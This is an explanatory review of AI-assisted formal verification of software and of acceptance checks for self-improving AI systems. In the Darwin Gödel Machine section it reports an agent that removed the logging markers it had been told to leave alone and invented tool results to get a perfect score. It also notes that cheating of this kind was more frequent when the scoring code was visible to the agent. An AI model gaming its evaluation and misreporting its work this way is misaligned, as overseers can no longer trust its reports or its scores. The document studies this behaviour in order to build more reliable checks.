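Google DeepMind tried to prove a stronger claim about one piece of software, the messaging app Signal. Experts have studied Signal's encryption protocol for years, but an error in the code could still make the app insecure even if the protocol is sound. In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (November 2026), Kohli and Chaudhuri announced that the agents of a system called AlphaProof Code had verified Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

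The agents proved four properties of messages between two people:

- **Confidentiality:** an attacker cannot read the messages.
- **Authenticity:** an attacker cannot forge a message.
- **Forward secrecy:** somebody who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two devices have agreed on fresh keys.

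These proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers and assume that the basic cryptographic operations are as strong as experts believe. A separate proof covers attackers with a future quantum computer, but only for the secrecy of the opening handshake. That proof is *symbolic*, meaning it treats cryptographic operations as perfect and ignores the small chance of breaking them by luck.

EconoTimes, citing the researchers' paper, gives the length of the proofs as about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Kohli and Chaudhuri describe them as over three million lines, so the two counts presumably include different things. The more important number is the roughly 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which define security and model the processor's instructions. On the higher count, there are about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line. This leaves people far less to read, but 26,000 lines is still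 a lot to check for small errors.

The agents worked on a small command-line program that uses Signal's library, compiled for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design found in most phones. The program sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs exclude key generation and do not cover the whole library or the app. The agents flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely.

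The researchers also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program. In each case, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems. This is useful for checking changes, because a failed proof attempt would not have established that the program violated the theorem. Two bugs are too few to estimate how many bad changes the theorems would stop.

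### Agents and an expert library

Both of these projects built special tools around their agents. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, asked how much an ordinary coding agent could prove. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, one *lemma* (a small theorem that helps to prove larger ones) at a time. Most of the lemmas came from Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs in which several threads share memory. Proving one such lemma can take an expert hours or days.

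| Collection | Lemmas proved |
|---|---|
| Iris's four core modules | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| Safety of types in Rust's standard library | 217 of 217 |
| reglang, a library about regular languages | 318 of 318 |
| Parts of Iris not yet translated into Lean | 72 of 72 |

Earlier AI systems had proved about one lemma in eight in reglang, a collection of Rocq theorems. On other such collections, the earlier systems that Kan and colleagues list proved roughly 12% to 48% of the theorems.

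The agent chose its own approach and could try up to thirty times. After each failure, it received the step that had failed and the statement it still had to prove. To prevent cheating, other rules blocked placeholders for missing proofs, new assumptions, and any attempt to drop or alter a lemma.

A perfect score on 4,864 lemmas leaves little doubt that agents can write expert-level proofs, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so for software that is still changing. The Iris proofs have been public for years, so the model may have learned some of them in training, although the 72 Lean lemmas had no Lean proofs to copy. Experts had also already divided the theory into true lemmas and put them in a workable order. After a program is edited, a true lemma may become false, and an agent could use all thirty attempts trying to prove it before anyone noticed.

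### How much of a proof survives an edit

Microsoft's SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, is probably the best case for studying upkeep, because its developers keep changing the code that researchers verify. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes correctness proofs for 16,700 lines of SymCrypt's Rust code, some of it experimental. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents prove that the translation meets the published standard. The Lean files total 237,000 lines, or about 14 for each line of Rust.

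One of their examples is a function called *reduce*, which returns the remainder when a number x is divided by 3,329. Its contract has two parts:

Precondition: x < 2 × 3,329 = 6,658
Postcondition: the result is x mod 3,329

The function computes the remainder with two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. Suppose a programmer replaces these steps with a simpler rule that subtracts 3,329 if x is at least 3,329 and otherwise leaves x unchanged. *reduce* then needs a new proof in Lean, but the same few lines might work again because automatic tools did most of the old proof. The proofs of other functions that call *reduce* use only its contract, so they remain valid.

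Suppose another edit lets a caller pass 7,000. The new rule would return 3,671, but the right answer is 342. The caller's proof fails because 7,000 breaks the precondition, and somebody has to change the caller or write a *reduce* that accepts larger numbers. If they change the contract, they have to recheck every function that relies on it. This is why a small change to seL4 could take a person-year to re-prove.

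Proofs about machine code may be more fragile than proofs about source code. Adding one instruction can move all the instructions after it to new addresses, and a new version of the compiler can change the program even if nobody has edited the source. How much of the proof has to change depends on how the agent organised it. There appears to be no published figure for how much of a 600,000-line proof survived one of Claude's patches.

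A proof about a copy of a program has the opposite weakness, because editing the real program does not affect it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had agents rewrite functions from CPython in Lean, line by line. The agents have finished 16% so far, in 613,318 lines of Lean, and have produced 418 bug reports. Lean rechecks every proof on every build, but if Python's developers edit a function, the proofs about its Lean copy will still pass even though they describe the old version. As with Cedar, a release check would have to rerun the tests that compare the copy with the real program, and somebody would have to update the copy before proving anything about the edit.

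### What re-proving costs

Rechecking an unchanged proof takes only computing time, though that may be considerable for millions of lines. Repairing a proof takes an expert's or an agent's time. If the edit changes what the software is supposed to do, a person also has to review the new specification, and producing proofs faster doesn't shorten that review.

AI has cut the time verification takes, at least for new proofs. Ho and colleagues spent about six months verifying one part of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers. They now say an agent takes about a week to specify, write and verify another whole algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' contribution, since the team's tools and lemma libraries improved over the same period.

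Other reports also suggest that AI can do proof work that has taken people weeks or months. Three people spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library in Rust. The AI system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* later produced a new proof without changing the code that runs, starting from the library's high-level contracts and a trusted set of mathematical facts. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, by the developers of a blockchain system, describes a Rocq proof that took four person-weeks in July 2025. The developers, who know the proof well, would not be surprised if agents could now do more than 95% of it, though this is a guess rather than a measurement.

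The evidence on keeping proofs up to date as code changes is mostly testimony. Ho and colleagues say that frequent changes to the code and the tools usually force many repairs, and that agents now do much of this tedious work. They do not try to quantify the benefit, because the agents and tools changed too much during the project. Very slow proofs for large functions still need human attention.

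Nobody seems to have published how long it typically takes or how much it costs to re-prove a program after an ordinary edit, or how often an agent fails to do so. Lim and colleagues write that the cost of the AI computation behind each proof, among other things, still has to fall. A useful study would take a year of real changes to a verified library, have an agent repair the proof after each one, and record the time, the cost and any change to the specification.

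The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) predicted in *Prediction* that AI would make verification far cheaper, and argued that people could then afford to verify much more software. The results of 2026 bear this out for first proofs of code with a clear specification, where the critics' argument that proofs cost too much no longer holds. SymCrypt makes it likely that maintaining proofs will also become cheaper, but critics can fairly ask for figures.

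### Whether a release can wait

Suppose an agent needs a day to repair a proof. A new version of the infusion pump's software might come out twice a year after months of other work, so the hospital would hardly notice the delay. But a team that merges 50 changes a day could not wait for each one's proof to be repaired in turn, because the queue would grow by 49 days' work every day.

Such a team could prove one version each night instead. If the proof failed, the team would have to find which of the day's changes was responsible. Repeatedly halving the batch would take about six more attempts, since 2<sup>6</sup> = 64, if only one change was at fault and each attempt gave a clear answer. The team could also reserve proofs for the few components where a mistake would be dangerous, as Amazon does with s2n, and release other changes after testing.

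Urgent security fixes are harder, because users remain exposed while the agent works. The owner could release the fix once it passes the tests and finish the proof afterwards, as long as the certificate records that only the tests have passed. The developers of seL4 already run hundreds of tests on every code change, and find it helpful when a test fails before anyone tries to verify the change. The agent could also start with a smaller theorem. For the buffer bug, it could prove that the patched function behaves exactly as before whenever a request fits within the remaining bytes, and leave the proof about the whole library until after the release.

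## What a proof assumes about the deployed system

Suppose an agent has proved that the infusion pump's dosing code meets a specification the hospital trusts. The proof is about source code, but the pump runs machine instructions that a compiler produced from that code. It runs them on a particular processor, alongside unverified software and with settings chosen for the ward. If any of these differs from what the proof assumes, the patient can get the wrong dose even though the proof is valid.

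Critics of proof expect faults to occur mainly in the gaps between a proof's assumptions and the deployed system. Defenders of proof mostly agree, but they see this as progress because reviewers then know where to look for faults.

### The links between a proof and a running system

| Link | What the proof assumes | How to remove or test the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs, and the build really runs it | Use a second checker, and submit false statements to confirm that it rejects them |
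| Translation | The version that the proof tool analyses behaves like the source code | Prove the translator correct, or run both versions on the same inputs |
| Compiler | The machine instructions do what the source code says | Use a verified compiler, or prove the compiled program |
| Processor model | The chip behaves as the model describes | Run the same instructions on the model and on real chips |
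| Surrounding code | Unproved code respects the preconditions | Prove it too, test it heavily, or check the preconditions as the program runs |
| Configuration and environment | Settings, data files, devices and users match the description | Test the exact combination, check settings at start-up, and release in stages |

*The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the seL4 kernel, lists what the kernel's proof assumes. The proof assumes that about 600 lines of assembly code are correct and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a sound state. It also assumes that the hardware works and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, so either their drivers must be verified separately or the hardware must restrict the devices' memory access.

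The list of assumptions has become shorter since the original 2009 proof, which was about C code and so required its users to trust the compiler. The group later used an automatic tool to prove that the compiled kernel matches the C code, provided the compiler uses only moderate optimisation. The group acknowledges one weakness: for one part of the memory system, people worked out by hand which conditions the kernel must meet, and the proof checker cannot detect a missing condition.

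The list has been a good guide to where faults would appear, because the small defects that seL4's developers later found were all in parts the proof leaves out, such as the start-up code.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems keep copies of the same data on several servers, and the copies must stay consistent even if messages go missing or a server crashes. The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the operating system, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. None were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are the hardest part to get right and the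 part that the proofs covered.

The bugs in the connecting layer mostly came from wrong assumptions about the network and storage. Verdi's server treated the result of a single network read as a whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. It also deleted its old saved copy of the data before safely writing the new one, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data with older data.

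One crash happened in code that Verdi's tools had generated from a function whose proof did not cover memory use. The function called itself once for every entry a slow server had missed, and with more than 500,000 missed requests it used up the memory set aside for such calls.

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the program still passed verification. In an infusion pump, a fault like this could deliver the same extra dose twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug.

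These results partly support the defenders, because users and developers of four unverified systems of the same kind reported 12 protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proved component can go wrong only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one. They do not compare the total number of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users.

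But nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer made a server crash or hang, which matters to anyone who chose a verified system for its reliability, even if the fault was outside the proved code. There is at least little to check, since the specifications, connecting code and auxiliary tools typically came to a few hundred lines. The researchers' tests for these parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet had the least unproved code, and the researchers found no bugs in its connecting layer. All three systems were research prototypes, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

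### The dispute over Cryspen's cryptographic libraries

In 2026, a public argument began over whether the company Cryspen had accurately described the limits of its proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in two of Cryspen's cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs. Nine were in unproved code. One of these nine arose because processors can store the bytes of a number in different orders, and it caused decryption failures in Signal. In another, a counter returned to zero after reaching its maximum, so the library could reuse a value that it must use only once.

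After Kobeissi published the first of these findings, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan said that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the proof tool, the translator, the compiler and the system libraries. An older library, HACL*, has about 135,000 lines of code generated from proved sources and 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years, its developers twice found bugs in the specifications, but users more often found bugs in the unproved C. Fonseca and colleagues found much the same pattern.

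Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. On the same day, Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, published *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which describes three bugs and refers to Cryspen as CE Labs.

The easiest to follow is in the specification of ML-KEM, the encryption standard that SymCrypt also implements. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3,328 into *d* bits and later expands them. To expand a number x, it multiplies by 3,329, divides by 2<sup>d</sup> and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do this rounding by adding half the divisor before it divides, then rounding down:

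Standard: (3,329 × x + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>
Cryspen's specification: (3,329 × x + 1,664) / 2<sup>d</sup>

The number 1,664, which is half of 3,329 rounded down, belongs in the formula for compression. With one bit, 0 should expand to 0, but the specification expands it to 832.

The program that customers run used the right formula, so a proof that it met the specification should have failed and exposed the mistake in the specification. But the build was set to accept that module's proofs without checking them. The second bug, a missing step in the specification of encryption, went undetected for the same reason.

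The third was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit in a single bit. By default, the build skipped modules that took a long time to prove, and Symbolic Software found no automated job that turned on full checking. Cryspen's status page nevertheless listed the lemma's module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen must reverify all the code before merging any proposed change. That is hard to reconcile with the false lemma, which had been in the code since March 2025.

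Bhargavan's claim was right in a narrow sense, because none of these three mistakes made the running program wrong. The more serious failing is that customers who relied on the status page believed a machine had checked proofs that it never had. If the next edit had put a real fault in one of the skipped modules, the build would have accepted that too.

A fourth mistake was in the processor model. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports a wrong specification for some of the Intel processor instructions that speed up digital signatures. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, the specification described a multiplication as a number times itself, so 3 × 5 would be 9. Proofs assume such descriptions are correct, so checking every proof would not reveal the error, but running the instruction on a real chip would reveal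 it almost immediately.

Cryspen has since changed some of its practices. Its *Security Policy* promises an advisory for every release with bug fixes, and Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the faults the company fixed. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides with Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as saying that the company "did not do great" with its advisories.

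Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic code, but AWS differed by rerunning its proofs automatically and stating clearly which parts of the code they covered. The dispute is therefore better evidence against using proofs carelessly than against proofs themselves.

### Checks that accept too much

Libcrux's build accepted a false lemma because it did not run the check, but a check that runs can also accept something false. In *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026), an AI model wrote programs to control a simulated steel mill, which flattens a hot slab in repeated passes. An audit tool translated each program into formulas for the solver Z3, which tried to prove a set of rules about the program.

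One rule was that the reduction per pass may change in only one direction as slabs get thicker. Where the translator could not handle the code, it kept an old value, so the formulas for 63 programs described a reduction that never changed. A constant satisfies the rule, so Z3 reported the rule as proved for all 63, including the best program, which actually breaks it.

Siboni and colleagues noticed and fixed the error before producing their final results. The repaired tool could not prove this rule for any of the 174 programs. Random tests then found 13 that broke it, though they missed the violation in the best program. The same mistake on the infusion pump could be dangerous. If the translator could not read the line that calculates the rate and left the rate at its starting value of 0, the tool would prove the 20 mL/h limit for every candidate, including any that exceed it.

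IronFleet's build tool had a similar fault. It stopped reading the verifier's report at the line with the number of errors, so it missed a later line showing that the solver had crashed. When the solver crashed, the tool would pass any program, even one with a false assertion. The solver crashed in the version that IronFleet's developers distributed, because they had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

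In Fonseca and colleagues' study, the critical tool bugs were all in code around the part that reasons about proofs. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier shows that the reasoning itself can also be wrong. Linux lets users load small programs into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic. Necula and Lee used proof-carrying code to make this safe, but Linux does not require a proof. Instead, its verifier calculates the range of values each variable could hold and rejects a program that might reach outside its permitted memory.

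This analysis takes many thousands of lines of code, and Linux developers have repeatedly had to fix cases where it calculated too narrow a range. Suppose a table has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. If the verifier calculates that a variable is at most 7 when it can be 8, it will accept a program that reads past the end of the table. With Necula and Lee's approach, the kernel would depend on only a small proof checker. Developers can also prove the range calculations correct, or compare them with the values that programs produce. Many Linux systems now let only privileged users load these programs, which limits the damage when the verifier wrongly accepts one.

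A simple precaution against all these failures is to test the check with candidates that it must reject. Before each release, the hospital's supplier could submit the pump code without the factor of 60 and, separately, the claim that 0 equals 1. If the tool accepts either, nobody should trust its other results. After finding the IronFleet bug, Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests of this kind that detect it. The check should also treat a crash, a timeout or a line it cannot translate as a reason to reject the candidate.

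### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The most damaging false acceptance of recent years involved a data file. CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor looks for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, so a crash in the sensor brings down the whole machine. The company regularly sends it files with rules for recognising new attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files caused a worldwide outage:

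1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. The automated tests and the first rules of this type had a *wildcard* in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.
3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that needed a real comparison in field 21. Its validator accepted the file because it also expected 21 fields.
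4. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list of 20, and crashed Windows.

Microsoft counted 8.5 million affected devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

The validator's postcondition was, in effect, that every field number is at most 21, but the sensor's precondition was that it is at most 20. A proof that took the number 21 from the same definition as the validator would have contained the same mistake. An attempt to prove that the sensor never reads outside its list, whatever the file contains, would have failed. That theorem would resemble those Anthropic proved for 123 libraries.

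Much simpler checks would also have worked. CrowdStrike now compares the two field counts when it builds the sensor, which would have caught the fault in February. It also tests each field with something other than a wildcard. A new check inside the sensor stops it from reading past the end of the list. The company has also introduced staged release for these files, which would have limited the number of machines that crashed.

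The best additional check would have been to load the exact file into the real sensor on a few Windows machines and leave them running. The sensor would have crashed as soon as Windows sent it an event of the kind the rule covered. Unlike the other pre-release checks, this one does not depend on somebody thinking of field counts or wildcards. CrowdStrike had run such a test on the rule type in its test environment, but with a different file. It now tests every new set of rules.

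Microsoft's certification programme also tested each version of the sensor, using the rule files that were current at the time. CrowdStrike describes those files as configuration data, not code, so a certified sensor could receive a new file without a new certification. A certificate for an exact version therefore needs to cover the data files too. If the hospital changes the list of drugs and concentrations stored in its pumps, the old certificate should not apply until somebody has tested the pump software with the new list.

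### Proving source code or compiled programs

A proof can rest on fewer assumptions if it is about the machine instructions themselves. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a project by two security companies to write such proofs for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. A proof about a compiled program does not depend on the compiler, and it also covers hand-written machine code. Leip adds that a complete model of how instructions behave can be simpler than a complete model of a programming language.

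Compilers are worth removing from the trusted base. Fonseca and colleagues cite an earlier study that found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. Eleven of the bugs were in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof.

A compiler can also remove a security property while keeping the program's results correct. In the pump's unlock code, for example, a programmer might write a comparison that always takes the same time, and the compiler might turn it into one that stops at the first wrong digit. Bhargavan says libcrux has no formal guarantee against this. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library, avoids the problem because AI models write it directly in assembly language. They then prove that each routine is correct and that its timing does not depend on secrets. The library covers six instruction sets, so its users have to trust six processor models.

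Zellic's first published proof covers a small program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Most of the difficulty was in glibc, the standard library that ordinary Linux programs use. glibc has several routines for comparing text, and the processor determines which one runs. The one in this proof has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The equivalent routine in musl, the simpler library that Anthropic used, has 14 instructions and four jumps when compiled for RISC-V. Most people run the 123 libraries on other processors and with glibc, so Anthropic's theorems do not cover the programs they use.

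Zellic's theorem holds only if the processor matches the one in the developers' test machine, the program's requests to Linux for memory succeed, and nothing outside the program interferes with it. Even then, the theorem doesn't rule out the program crashing or getting stuck during start-up. The processor condition is particularly easy to break, because somebody could copy the same file to a newer computer, where glibc might use a routine that the proof doesn't cover.

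A proof about source code can survive a new compiler or processor, but only if the compiler translates the code correctly each time. The seL4 group combines a source proof, maintained by people and agents, with an automatic tool that checks each compiled version against that source. This combination looks best for software that changes often. Proving the compiled program directly makes more sense for code whose exact instructions matter, such as cryptography, and for programs whose source is unavailable.

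### Whether the assumptions are easier to inspect than the code

Defenders of proof reply that every method of checking depends on assumptions, and that proofs at least force people to write most of them down. The trusted base, meaning everything people must take on trust, can be much smaller than the software and its proof. The Signal proofs in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) are an extreme case, in which millions of lines depend on a trusted base of about 26,000. HACL* relies on 1,800 lines of unproved C, little more than 1% of the size of its generated code. Leip points out that much of the trusted base is also reusable. Once people have examined a proof checker and a processor model, the next program adds only its own specification to what they must examine.

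This is a strong reply when the list is accurate, as the records of seL4 and HACL* suggest. It is much weaker when people maintain the list by hand, because the list can stop matching the build, as happened at Cryspen. The build should produce the list, since it already has the information about which modules it skipped, which compiler it used and which proofs it accepted without checking.

A list of assumptions leaves out any that nobody has noticed. CrowdStrike's engineers did not know that they were relying on two field counts being equal. Siboni and colleagues found a similar unnoticed assumption in their best program, for which Z3 had correctly proved three safety rules. In one test, the program had to roll a slab down to 2 mm and had reached 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly more than the 3.4 mm allowed in one pass, so the program requested a reduction of 0.5 mm. The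 simulated mill ignores reductions under 1 mm, so the slab stayed the same and the program repeated its request until the run ended. The program depended on the mill carrying out every pass it requested, which none of the three rules covered.

Testing the whole system is the best way to find such assumptions, which is why seL4's developers still do it. Once people know about an assumption, a program can often check it on every machine. The pump could be programmed not to start if its processor, software or drug list differed from those in its certificate, but it still could not measure the drug concentration in the bag that the nurse has just attached.

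## Changes that an AI system makes to itself

When an AI system edits its own code, an error in one accepted change can affect every later change. Suppose an agent maintains the infusion pump's software and also tries to improve itself. If it accepts a change that makes it worse at noticing unit errors, it will propose worse changes from then on. If it can also edit the tests, the tests may stop catching those errors.

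Most current systems that modify themselves leave the language model unchanged and edit the program around it, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps. That program is ordinary code, so a propose-and-check loop can handle it in principle. The dispute is over whether a check stays reliable over many successive changes.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed the strictest acceptance rule. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber's later overview of AI, *2006* (2007), lists what it starts with:

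- Axioms describe its hardware, its original code and whatever is known about its environment.
- A *utility function* scores outcomes, for example by the total reward the machine can expect in future.
- A *proof searcher* tries pairs of a program and a proof until it proves that using the program to rewrite the code will raise expected utility.

The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than searching longer for a different rewrite. The machine may rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, if it can prove that the change helps. It can replace its utility function only if replacing it is better according to the current one.

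Nobody has suitable axioms for an agent built on a language model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of adding a tool for running tests, which sounds useful but could confuse a model trained to work differently. The only practical way to find out is to try it. Hibbard also objects, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that a proof about the outside world has to assume probabilities for what might happen, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate based on the same assumptions.

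A Gödel machine also has to ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that if programs may run for any length of time, a check that relies on a fixed proof system misses infinitely many real improvements. They also show that for any automated check meant to accept every improvement and nothing else, there is a candidate it misjudges. The candidate runs the check on itself, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected. A time limit on candidates prevents this, because the check takes longer to run than the limit allows.

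### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A self-improving system's successor will write successors of its own, so the first system would like to prove that it can trust whatever the second one proves. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. It applies to any consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic:

If the logic proves "if X is provable, then X is true", it also proves X.

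Suppose agent A builds agent B, which uses the same logic and acts only after proving that an action is safe. A would like to argue as follows:

1. B will take an action only if it has proved the action safe.
2. Whatever B proves is true.
3. Therefore, whatever B does is safe.

To use the second step in general, A must be able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for every X, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, A could then prove that 0 = 1, so its logic would be contradictory and its proofs worthless. A can avoid this by building a successor with a weaker logic, but that successor would have to give its own successor an even weaker logic. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied such chains of agents in 2013 and called the problem the *Löbian obstacle*.

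Researchers have proposed several ways around this obstacle. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver suggests letting the machine rewrite only some of its code, so that the new part can reason but not act. Weaver also describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in which each agent in an endless chain can justify the next, and no agent's reasoning falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the rules of the logic so that the obstacle does not arise. Another idea is for A to give B's conclusions a high probability instead of trying to prove them all true. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) considers this a partial solution.

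This obstacle matters less for releasing software than it first appears, because an owner does not need a proof that the successor will always reason correctly. The owner can keep one proof checker outside the system and use it to check every version's proofs. Löb's theorem does not rule out a proof that a particular program never runs a pump above 20 mL/h, whoever wrote the program. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an agent that rewrote its own tools and workflow over 15 generations while its proof checker, Lean, stayed fixed. Lean cannot prove its own soundness either, so people have to trust its logic for other reasons. An external checker works only for properties that somebody can state formally, so it cannot show that a new version is a better programmer.

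### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and their co-authors replaced the proof with benchmark scores. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an *archive* of coding agents, which at first contains a single simple agent. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes an improvement and makes it in a copy of its code.
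3. The system tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20% for the first agent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models did not change, but the agent used them better, for example by editing single passages instead of whole files, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

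At least some of these gains carried over to a benchmark that was not used in development. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

The archive's acceptance rule admits agents that score worse than their parents. This helped the search, since two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, and a bad agent in the archive wastes only computing time. The same rule would be a poor release check, because a bad version used in a hospital could hurt someone.

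In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools that it had never run. The scoring functions relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote to a log whenever a tool ran. After only two modifications, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, which it had been instructed not to change, while still inventing tool results. The researchers hid the scoring functions from the agent and found that this kind of cheating was more common when the functions were visible. Hiding them did not prevent the cheating, because the agent could still edit the code that wrote the markers.

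Later systems let the agent edit more of the loop. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes. Its score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, and it improved at designing rewards for training robots. The researchers kept the evaluation fixed and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify by how well their descendants perform. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system has to estimate that value from the descendants it has tested. Neither successor's rule guarantees that a new agent is better than its parent.

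### An error budget for a long run of changes

Benchmark scores are noisy, so a worthless change will sometimes appear to help. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of accepting a worthless change, and the system tries 100 of them. If the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is:

1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup> = 99.4%

On average it will accept five. If the tests are independent and each has only a 0.05% chance of error, the chance of accepting at least one falls to 1 − 0.9995<sup>100</sup>, or 4.9%. If they are not independent, the chance is still at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 100 × 0.05% = 5%.

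This calculation needs the number of changes in advance, and a self-improving system may not have one. The Statistical Gödel Machine, from Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, divides a fixed *error budget* among any number of changes. If the owner accepts a 5% chance of ever adopting a change that is not an improvement, the *k*th test may have an error rate of:

5% / (k × (k + 1))

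| Test | Permitted error rate |
|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% |
| 2nd | 0.83% |
| 10th | 0.045% |
| 100th | 0.0005% |

Since 1 / (k × (k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the first *n* rates add up to 5% × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which never reaches 5%.

The system may use any method to find a promising candidate. It then freezes the candidate, reserves a share of the total permitted error for the test, and compares the candidate with the current version on fresh data. The test uses up that share even if the candidate fails.

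Wu and colleagues tried this on a program that classifies images. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate in a comparison on 25,000 randomly drawn images, so the system adopted it. The next had looked 0.4 points better during development but was 0.02 points worse in the comparison, so the system rejected it. These two tests show that the procedure works, but not how often it makes mistakes over a long run. The current version of the paper no longer counts some of the 2025 results as certified improvements.

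In a simulation with known answers, accepting any change that looked better on eight examples led to at least one mistake in 76.5% of runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a fixed 5% error rate, with no overall error budget, also produced no mistakes and needed slightly fewer evaluations. The budget provides a guarantee that the fixed rate lacks, but this simulation does not show that it makes a practical difference.

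Strict tests need a lot of data. With a simple test that Wu and colleagues analyse, about 59,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting the first change if it truly raises the score by 2 percentage points. The figure only roughly doubles, to about 126,000, by the hundredth change. With 500 comparisons, the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the first change would have to raise the score by about 22 points for the same chance of acceptance. Better tests need less data, but a small benchmark still cannot confirm small gains.

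*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports this problem in two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, tested with 200 validation examples. One version accepted no changes, and the other accepted three across all its runs. The paper's method, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts, which lets more good ones through.

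The guarantee proved for TRUST is weak. With the paper's settings, the expected share of bad changes is at most 30%, but a change counts as bad only if it lowers the true score by at least 10 percentage points, so many smaller losses could add up. The proof also assumes a limit on how much reusing the same validation examples can inflate a candidate's score.

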